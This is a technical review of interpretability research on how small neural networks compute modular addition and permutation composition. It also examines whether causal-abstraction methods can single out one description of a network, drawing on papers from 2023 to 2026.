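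*Attacking the Representation Manifold* applies the shared account to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a network's embeddings chosen to cause a wrong answer. Successful attacks concentrated on the frequencies that the network used, as the account predicts. But how well an attack on one network worked on another depended on how many features the two had in common, so networks that follow the same abstract algorithm can have different weaknesses. Relabelling the numbers in the same way for both networks can rename their frequencies, but it doesn't change whether they share them.

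### Whether waves and cosets compete

For a single unit, the Fourier and coset descriptions are nearly equivalent. A wave's frequency and phase determine which numbers it is positive for, so the Fourier description implies the coset one. The reverse isn't true, because a cosine and a square wave can be positive for the same numbers. The coset description therefore leaves out the strength of the response, such as the decline from 1 to 0.892 in the table for modulus 67, but it also covers the nearly square waves that Swaroop found in trained ReLU networks.

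Swaroop also proved that the exact shape of the weights matters less as networks get wider. In idealised networks with random phases, accuracy approaches 100 per cent whether the input and output weights are both cosines, both square waves, or square waves at the input and cosines at the output. Swaroop's tests with 64 units showed that the shape does matter in narrow networks, so a description that gives only the cosets would not fully explain their performance.

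The two descriptions match most closely when a wave's period divides the modulus exactly. For example, Goodfire sorts the addition units of Llama-3.1-8B both by remainder and by circle. When no exact cosets exist, as with modulo 113, the coset description has to take its ordering of the numbers from the wave. In groups with many subgroups, such as permutations, cosets exist independently of waves, and researchers have proposed them as a rival to the Fourier account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits later work by Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts for these groups too.

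## How do rival accounts of permutation networks compare?

Networks that combine permutations are the clearest example of researchers describing the same kind of network in different ways. The group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups, and therefore many exact cosets.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that permutation networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the same set-up and concluded that the networks detect cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a description that covers both findings and tested it by turning it into a proof.

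### Permutations and their matrices

A permutation of five objects rearranges them among places 1 to 5. There are 120 such permutations, and they form the group S5. Here xy means y followed by x. The order matters. For example, if y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3, then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 3, but yx moves it to place 2.

The network receives the permutations x and y as one-hot lists with 120 entries each and scores each of the 120 possible answers. It has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and no attention. Each unit outputs ReLU(L(x) + R(y)), where L(x) and R(y) are numbers that the unit's weights assign to x and y.

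An irreducible representation, or irrep, turns every permutation into a matrix, so that carrying out two permutations in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. "Irreducible" means that the matrices can't be split into smaller independent blocks. For example, if three items sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. These matrices can't be split further because no line through the centre stays in place under all six permutations.

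The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the triangle example, the trace is highest for the permutation that moves nothing, where it is 2. It is 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation by a third of a turn.

For five items, the triangle becomes a four-dimensional figure with five evenly spaced corners. This gives the standard irrep of S5, whose matrices are 4 × 4. The trace of each matrix is the number of items its permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. S5 has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. For modular addition, the irreps with real entries are mostly rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, so irreps play the same role for permutations that waves play for modular addition.

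### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed the following algorithm, in which ρ(x) is the irrep matrix for x:

1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The ReLU units multiply them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. The output weights score each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace is highest when z = xy.

This is the Fourier account from 2023 when the group is the numbers modulo 113. The trace at frequency k is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

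The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied relied almost entirely on two irreps, sign and standard. Their trace patterns explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the input weights lay almost entirely in the 17 of 120 dimensions that belong to them. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two were always off. When the researchers removed the entries of the standard irrep's ρ(xy) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that guessing would give.

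These results show which irreps the network uses, but the multiplication in step 2 is less clear. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read it directly from the weights. If s and t are the signs of x and y, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

so four units are enough. They expected something similar for 4 × 4 matrices but did not work it out. In the units for the standard irrep, the entries of ρ(xy) explained only 11 per cent of the variance. Most of the rest depended on x or y alone.

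They also recovered the matrices ρ(xy) from the hidden layer almost exactly, but they first kept only the part of the activity that the entries of ρ(xy) can express. So the recovery shows that this part is present and complete, but not that the units produced it by multiplying matrices.

### Detecting cosets

Stander and colleagues noticed that, for many units, L(x) and R(y) took only a few distinct values, which matched cosets. One unit they describe checks whether xy moves the item in place 5 to place 1.

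Suppose y takes the item in place 5 to place i, and x takes the item in place j to place 1. If i = j, the item goes from place 5 to place i and then to place 1. If i and j differ, the item ends up somewhere else. The unit only needs to compare i with j, and it can do this with the following values:

| Place (j for x, i for y) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(x) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
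| R(y) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when the places match. Each column stands for 24 permutations. For example, all the permutations x that send place 2 to place 1 have L(x) = 2. They form a coset of the subgroup that fixes place 1.

ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the unit detects only some mismatches. If i = 4 and j = 2, the unit outputs 4, which rules out xy taking place 5 to place 1. If i = 2 and j = 4, the sum is −4 and the output is 0, the same as for a match. Another unit with all its signs reversed would output 4 in this case, so the two together would distinguish matches from mismatches. The output weights can then lower the scores of the answers that the two units rule out. There are 25 statements of the form "place 5 goes to place 1", and knowing which of them are true identifies the permutation.

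Stander and colleagues tested how common such units are. They added up a unit's variance inside each coset of a subgroup and divided the total by the unit's overall variance. They tried every subgroup for every unit in 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six objects. For more than 99.2 per cent of the units, some subgroup gave a ratio below 1, and most of these ratios were below one in a million. Removing the units that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two.

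This is strong evidence that the pattern exists and matters. The matrix account doesn't predict the pattern, because an arbitrary mixture of the entries of ρ(x) would usually take a different value for each permutation.

### Causal tests that a wrong account also passes

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways that should help or harm a coset detector, and the results matched all their predictions. Flipping the signs of both L and R should do little harm, because their sum is still zero for the same pairs. Flipping only one should ruin the comparison. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single unit could then test cleanly for a zero sum.

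Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks can't be using exact cosets.

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the signs of L and R | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
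| Flip the sign of L only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. The coset account could have failed these tests, but passing them does little to support it over its rivals.

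The account by Wu and colleagues can explain what had looked like the most distinctive result, the fall in loss when the absolute value replaces ReLU. Stander and colleagues called this "a very strange property" that the matrix account doesn't predict. ReLU(z) equals ½z + ½|z|, and Wu and colleagues point out that the ½z parts cancel across the units in their account, so only the ½|z| parts affect the scores. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident.

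### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues also argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. One example is the match between scores and traces. Suppose a network scores a candidate z by counting the places that xy and z send to the same destination. This count equals the number of items that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place. The trace of xyz⁻¹ in the standard irrep is the same number minus 1, so a network that counts shared cosets produces the predicted trace pattern without multiplying any matrices.

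The weights' concentration on a few irreps has a similar explanation. If L(x) depends only on which place x takes to place 1, it is a linear combination of the entries in one row of a permutation matrix, which is the sum of a constant and a part that belongs to the standard irrep. Apart from the constant, a unit that detects these cosets will therefore look like one that stores part of an irrep matrix. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network stores or multiplies full matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

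They also argue, less convincingly, that the network computes with cosets, not irreps. Units that detect the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. The average was −0.2 per cent for units that detect cosets of different but related subgroups, even though these units often share an irrep. But a standard theorem that Chughtai and colleagues cite implies that different entries of an irrep's matrices are also uncorrelated, so a network that stored matrices could show the same low correlation.

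The coset account also leaves gaps. Wu and colleagues note that many choices of L and R add up to zero for the right pairs, and some of them would give a poor network. The account explains little about the output weights, except that they are lower for the answers in the coset. Neither team had explained how the units combine to give the right answer.

### Shuffling a finite set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found the missing structure by looking at which mixtures of irrep entries each unit uses. Their account starts from a finite set of vectors that every permutation moves onto one another. For the standard irrep, these are the five corners of the four-dimensional figure. Each unit has a pair of vectors from the set, b and b′, and its weights are

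L(x) = b · ρ(x)a

R(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′

output weight for z = −b · ρ(z)b′

up to a scaling factor. Here a is a fixed vector that all the units in the group share. There is at least one unit for every pair of vectors, so the standard irrep needs 5 × 5 = 25 units.

The unit that compares i with j has this form. Its b is corner 1, its b′ is corner 5, and a corresponds to the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. Its output weight is −4/5 for answers that send place 5 to place 1 and 1/5 for all others. The new claim is that the other 24 units use the same list a.

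The units pick out the right answer by comparing entries in the shared list a. A candidate z gives a destination for each of five items, and each item has its own unit. For each item, let i be the place to which y moves it, and let j be the place from which x would move an item to the destination given by z. The unit outputs the jth entry of a minus the ith entry if that is positive, and this output lowers the candidate's score. If z = xy, then i = j for all five items, so none of these units lowers the score.

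If z is wrong, i and j differ for at least two claims. Over the five claims, i and j each take every value from 1 to 5 once, so the five differences sum to zero. If the entries of a are all different, at least one difference is positive, so at least one unit lowers the score. The units with reversed signs are therefore unnecessary. With the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, the right answer scores 8 and the closest wrong answers score 6 for every one of the 14,400 input pairs. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that for irreps like this one, no wrong answer can score higher than the right one, whatever a is.

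Wu and colleagues' account explains both earlier observations. L(x) is a mixture of the entries of one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, because following x with any permutation that leaves b in place doesn't change the value. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any list of weights that belongs to one irrep and is constant on cosets must come from such a set of vectors. For a single list of weights, their account is therefore equivalent to the two earlier ones combined, but it also describes how the weights within a unit, and the units within a group, fit together.

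It also corrects the matrix account. The 25 units together compute ρ(x)Zρ(y), where Z is a fixed matrix that depends on a and the set of vectors. The matrix account requires Z to be a multiple of the identity, which leaves every vector's direction unchanged. In general Z isn't, so the scores should resemble the trace but not match it. With the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, the correlation between the scores and the trace is about 0.73. This may be partly why the traces left 15 per cent of the variance unexplained in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied.

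### Why networks prefer some irreps

In 50 networks trained from different starting weights, the standard irrep appeared much more often than the sign-standard irrep, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn irreps with fewer dimensions more often, but that can't explain this difference, because both irreps have four dimensions. The sign-standard irrep also performs better for weights of the same total size.

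Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of units required. Multiplying by the sign can turn a corner into its opposite, so the smallest set of vectors for the sign-standard irrep has ten members instead of five. A full set of units therefore takes up 100 (10 × 10) of the 128 available, compared with 25 for the standard irrep.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest set of vectors | Units for all pairs |
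|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional irrep | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The sign irrep is a special case that needs only two to four units, and networks learned it very often. The six-dimensional irrep would need more units than the networks have, and none of the 50 learned it.

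Wu and colleagues list 12 as the set size for the second five-dimensional irrep, but they also say that 12 of the 120 permutations leave each of its vectors in place, which implies a set size of 120/12 = 10. They report that the order of set sizes matches how often networks learn each irrep. The match is less clear in the middle of the table, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the sign-standard and both five-dimensional irreps as about equally common.

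### Turning a description into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared descriptions more strictly by using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every input gives its accuracy. A correct description of the network should allow a shorter calculation that still guarantees a high accuracy. The calculation must use the worst case for everything the description leaves out, so gaps lower the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards descriptions that are both accurate and simple.

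Gross and colleagues first tried it on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it to the output. Running all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that used the separate paths through the network took about 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95.3 per cent accuracy. A proof that used more of the description took about 2 million but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

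Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the description more closely, which is the main reason to use the method for judging descriptions. The method's main weakness is that small unexplained errors in several parts of a network can combine. A proof has to allow for the worst combination, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice, so the guarantee can fall to zero.

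For a permutation network, the calculation has four steps:

1. Use the description to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose because its weights differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

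Suppose the right answer leads by 2 in the idealised network, and each score in the real network is within 0.6 of its idealised value. The right answer's score could fall by at most 0.6 and a wrong answer's could rise by at most 0.6, so the right answer still leads by at least 0.8. If the scores could differ by 1.1, the lead might disappear, and the pair would not count even if the real network answers it correctly.

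The vector-set description saves time in step 2. In the idealised network, the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every input pair and we only need to compute it for one. If someone labels the units wrongly, the idealised network will be far from the real one and the guarantee will be low, but still true.

### Guarantees for 100 networks

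Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. The coset description gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for every network, while the vector-set description gave 50.4 per cent on average. Calculating the vector-set guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input.

The average combines guarantees close to 100 per cent for about half the networks with guarantees close to zero for the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the networks departed from their description. In some of these, the units didn't share the same vector a. Such networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked units for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as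 Yip and colleagues' numerical integral does for modular addition.

The 55 networks that fitted the description had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. Since 55 per cent of 91.7 is 50.4, the other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The 91.7 per cent fairly measures how well the description works where it applies, but not how often it applies, because the researchers selected those networks by checking whether their weights had the right form. The description applied to 52 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and to only 22 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five.

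The saving in time is also modest. In theory, the number of steps grows with the square of the group's size rather than its cube, but the measured speedup for S5 was only threefold. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the time spent finding the description. For each network, Wu and colleagues ran an automatic labelling procedure several times and kept the labels that gave the highest guarantee. The guarantee is still valid, but the whole process isn't a quick substitute for testing.

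### What a failed guarantee says about cosets

The result of 0 per cent is weak evidence against the coset account, because Stander and colleagues described it in words and Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn it into a calculation. Wu and colleagues averaged each unit's input weights over cosets and made worst-case assumptions about anything the account didn't specify. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

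One such choice involves the bias, a fixed number that the network adds to each answer's score. The coset account omits it, although it is large in practice. To make the test fairer, Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias, but the guarantee was still zero. More fundamentally, the account leaves out the fact that the units share a list of values, which makes their outputs add up correctly. The 0 per cent therefore shows that the published account is incomplete, not that the units fail to detect cosets. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the units do detect cosets in all the networks they examined, including those their own description couldn't explain.

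A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because an incorrect description is unlikely to lead to an idealised network so close to the real one. Wu and colleagues also replaced the real weights with the idealised ones in the networks that fitted, and the loss fell every time. But the method tests only the idealised weights and the shortcut for checking them, so it can't distinguish between descriptions that imply the same weights and shortcut. The result also depends on which measure of performance the proof covers. When Wu and colleagues tried to guarantee a low loss instead of a high accuracy, they got no useful guarantee, even with the vector-set description.

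### Later results

A theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) supports part of the vector-set account. It applies to squaring units trained on the complete table of any finite group, under an approximation that holds while the scores are small. With random starting weights, each unit almost surely learns a single irrep. For irreps like those of S5, the unit's input weights take the form b · ρ(x)a, and its output weights line up with them as Wu and colleagues had observed.

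This gives the irrep description support from training that the coset description lacks. The theorem doesn't require b to belong to a finite set of vectors, and without such a set the weights needn't be constant on cosets. The theorem also treats each unit separately, so it doesn't explain why the units share the same vector a in about half the ReLU networks but not in the rest.

*Sequential Group Composition* finds that when networks have to combine a sequence of group elements, they learn the irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on the input encoding. But the encoding is unlikely to explain the preference for the standard irrep over the sign-standard one, because one-hot inputs contain both with equal strength. The best available explanation for that preference is still the number of units each irrep needs.

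## Can causal experiments single out one description?

The coset account of permutation networks passed its causal tests, but networks with no exact cosets passed the same tests. Those tests covered only a few chosen changes. Causal abstraction is stricter because it requires a description to predict the network's response to every intervention of a given kind. If only one description of a network could meet this standard, researchers could choose between descriptions without relying on mathematical taste.

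### Matching a network to an algorithm

A causal model is a set of variables and a rule for computing each one from others. One can write an algorithm as a causal model, and a neural network already is one, with a variable for each unit's activation. An intervention overrides one or more of the rules, for example by holding a variable at 1, and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables makes interventions on the two agree. If ω turns each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, the condition is

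τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. Most experiments use interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one it takes on another input. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the definition with a puzzle that psychologists use to test abstract thinking in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple circuit solves this for four inputs, A1 to A4, that are each 0 or 1:

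- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise.

Each rule is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal.

Geiger and colleagues then write down a network with four inputs, two layers of four ReLU units and one output. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). Let d be the sum of the first two units and e the sum of the other two, so that d and e are the distances within each pair. The output is

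ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

A minus sign appears to be missing before 0.99 in the printed version, and the example doesn't work without it. With it, the output is 0 when the pairs show the same relation and 0.01 when they don't.

We can match the network to the circuit by reading B1 as 1 when the first two units are equal, B2 as 1 when the other two are equal, and C as 1 when the output is 0. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, all four units are 0 and the answer is yes. If we replace the first two units with their values from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0, the network outputs 0.01, meaning no. The circuit gives the same answer when B1 changes to 0 and B2 stays at 1. Values from a run on 0, 1, 0, 0 would have the same effect, so the circuit can ignore which member of the pair is larger.

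### Two circuits that become one

Geiger and colleagues' second circuit has the same inputs and answers as the first but different steps. D1, like B1, is 1 if A1 = A2. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2, so nothing uses D1. An intervention that changes B1 therefore always changes the answer, while one that changes D1 never does.

A recoding of the variables removes this difference. Let B1 equal D1, and let B2 be 1 when D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise:

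| First pair, second pair | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different, same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different, different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column correctly compares the second pair, although the second circuit has no variable for that comparison. The recoding is invertible, because D2 is 1 exactly when B1 = B2. Interventions also carry over, but they become more complicated. Setting B1 to 1 has the same effect as holding D1 at 1 and rewriting the rule for D2 so that it compares only A3 and A4.

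Geiger and colleagues call this kind of invertible recoding a translation. They say a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after an admissible translation. Whether the second circuit implements the first therefore depends on which translations are admissible.

Forbidding all translations would be too strict. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same puzzle and could not match the first circuit to any sets of individual units. After they rotated the axes of a hidden layer, the circuit matched. Requiring a match to individual units would make sense only if networks stored each quantity in its own units, which the privileged basis created by ReLU doesn't guarantee.

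### Counting the descriptions of a tiny network

Many descriptions can match even without unusual recodings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subset of its units.

They started from the network and looked for circuits that compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, then for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and looked for units that match each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks that both results are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either result is true.

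| What could have been unique | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings of a circuit as logic gates | 536 on average, 45,543 in total |
| Algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy | Both of the two tried |
| Locations for those two algorithms | 159 |

One circuit can have many readings. Suppose a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its inputs are 1. The unit is an OR gate if we count only 0 as "off", and an AND gate if we count both 0 and 1 as "off". Both readings fit the activations, and the search accepts any reading that does.

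The 45,543 readings are therefore weak evidence against uniqueness, because they didn't have to be tested by intervening on the gates. The 159 locations did have to pass that test, and they cover two algorithms that treat the inputs differently. One has the same intermediate values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other distinguishes those inputs but has the same intermediate values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related point: there can be several mappings between a network and an algorithm even when both are fixed.

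Larger networks had many more descriptions. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Some of this growth is expected, since a layer of five units has 31 non-empty subsets and a layer of two has three. In this experiment, they looked for algorithm matches by trying every formula for the task up to a fixed depth. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

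Changes to training did not eliminate the ambiguity. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of readings, and had no significant effect on the algorithm matches. Méloux and colleagues also varied the loss at which training stopped, and concluded that better training was unlikely to remove the ambiguity by itself. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, up to about four gates.

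That last result suggests that XOR is unusually easy to misdescribe. It has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong description has few chances to fail. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, also trained small networks on logical tasks and found that task complexity strongly predicted the number of equivalent circuits. The simpler the task, the more redundant circuits there were for a single causal pathway. Wider hidden layers also increased the number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

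If most of the alternatives are redundant copies along one pathway, the network's algorithm may be unambiguous even though its location is not. Modular addition should also rule out more wrong descriptions than XOR does, because a description has to fit 12,769 pairs of inputs. The exhaustive search used for XOR can't confirm this, because 512 hidden units have too many subsets to check.

### Groups of units in language models

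In pretrained language models, researchers can enumerate alternatives only within a small group of units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Ömer Tekin Yavuz chose groups of 12 units and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

Yavuz asked a model who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer Scar, one first has to identify the main character, Simba. Copying in the values of 12 units from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is made the model prefer Simba to Scar. The same method worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, in three models with between one and two billion weights. Copying the values of 12 random units never had this effect.

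The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight units, depending on the model and question. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

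A separate experiment shows that an interchange intervention can expose a mistake that deleting units does not. Setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random units did almost nothing. When Yavuz instead gave the chosen units the values they had on questions about other countries, the answer barely changed, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the units to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city, although the zeroing result had made them seem to store facts about capitals.

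Other studies of language models also found alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that perform the same task well but share very little structure. One had only three connections, and the model could still do the task when any one of them was removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole hidden layers were consistent within a task, but they overlapped so much between tasks that they gave little information about any particular task. Circuits made of individual units were specific to a task but inconsistent within it. The choice of parts can therefore make a circuit look more or less unique than it is.

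### With any mapping allowed, every algorithm fits

All these searches considered a limited set of mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the limit. They proved that if any invertible recoding of each layer is admissible, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
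- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- For every layer and every answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers interchange interventions, including repeated ones. It constructs a recoding layer by layer:

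1. Only countably many states of a layer can arise from actual inputs and earlier swaps, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. One can therefore choose a recoding in which any two of these states differ on every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the layer's whole state.
2. Give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate. Since the coordinate identifies the state, a lookup table can turn it into the correct value of the variable.
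3. A swap combines a coordinate from one run with the remaining coordinates from another. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the recoding can still send it to any unused state of the network. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. There are uncountably many such states, so every combination can have its own and the recoding stays invertible.

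The recoding thus contains the algorithm's output for every possible swap. The network supplies only its ordinary outputs and, for each possible output, a way to produce it from some internal state. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting.

The second assumption fails for some modular addition networks. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the inputs (3, 5) and (5, 3) produce exactly the same hidden state. This rules out only algorithms whose later steps depend on the order of the inputs. If we treat (3, 5) and (5, 3) as one input, the assumption can hold again, and the proof gives no reason to prefer waves over any other method that ignores order.

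A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks. They used the puzzle about pairs, with each object represented by four numbers, and networks with 16 units per hidden layer. The match to the two-comparison circuit became much worse in the third layer when the mappings were rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer when they were flexible and nonlinear.

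When the test was repeated on networks with random weights, which had never learned the puzzle, the most flexible mapping reached an interchange accuracy of over 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. These networks don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so most of the apparent algorithm must have come from the mapping.

The results were similar for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose the recipient. Nonlinear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. They also matched it, less accurately, to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

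The search failed for an algorithm that copies the first object of the puzzle and then computes the answer in one step. Interchange accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear mapping was still too limited. Geiger and colleagues stress that the mappings were hard to find, but this applies mainly to the copying algorithm, since the other algorithms had nearly perfect matches.

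### What stops a rock from running a program?

Philosophers discussed this problem long before researchers began to interpret neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from physical states to program states, almost anything runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues credit an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss, citing Mark Sprevak's 2018 survey of these triviality arguments.

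A rock passes through four slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun, and a program switches between "on" and "off". If we label the rock's first and third states "on" and the others "off", the rock goes through the same sequence as the program.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). On his account, a program's state has several components, and each must correspond to a part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do. The labels on the rock fail this test because they only record what happened, not what the rock would have done if one part had been in a different state.

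Causal abstraction makes the same demand precise, and Sutter and colleagues show that meeting it isn't enough. Their mappings give each variable its own coordinate and correctly predict the result of every swap. Geiger and colleagues call this a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. But it is narrower in one respect, because the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, which doesn't solve a task or keep track of its inputs.

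One could defend Chalmers by arguing that the recoded coordinates are not parts of the network, since each one depends on a whole layer. But this argument would also exclude rotated coordinates, which Geiger and colleagues needed to find the pair-comparing circuit in a trained network. Any defense must use a criterion that allows the rotation and excludes the lookup table, and must justify that criterion by something other than the fact that it gives this result.

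### Allowing only linear mappings

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This is reasonable because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so it can extract a linearly stored quantity in one step. A quantity that takes a ten-layer network to extract may be present in the activations but not available to the next layer.

Linear mappings also have few adjustable numbers with which to encode a lookup table. A rotation of 16 units has 120, however many swaps it has to get right. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear mappings came close to a perfect match with the 410-million-weight Pythia model only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping was nearly perfect throughout, including before training.

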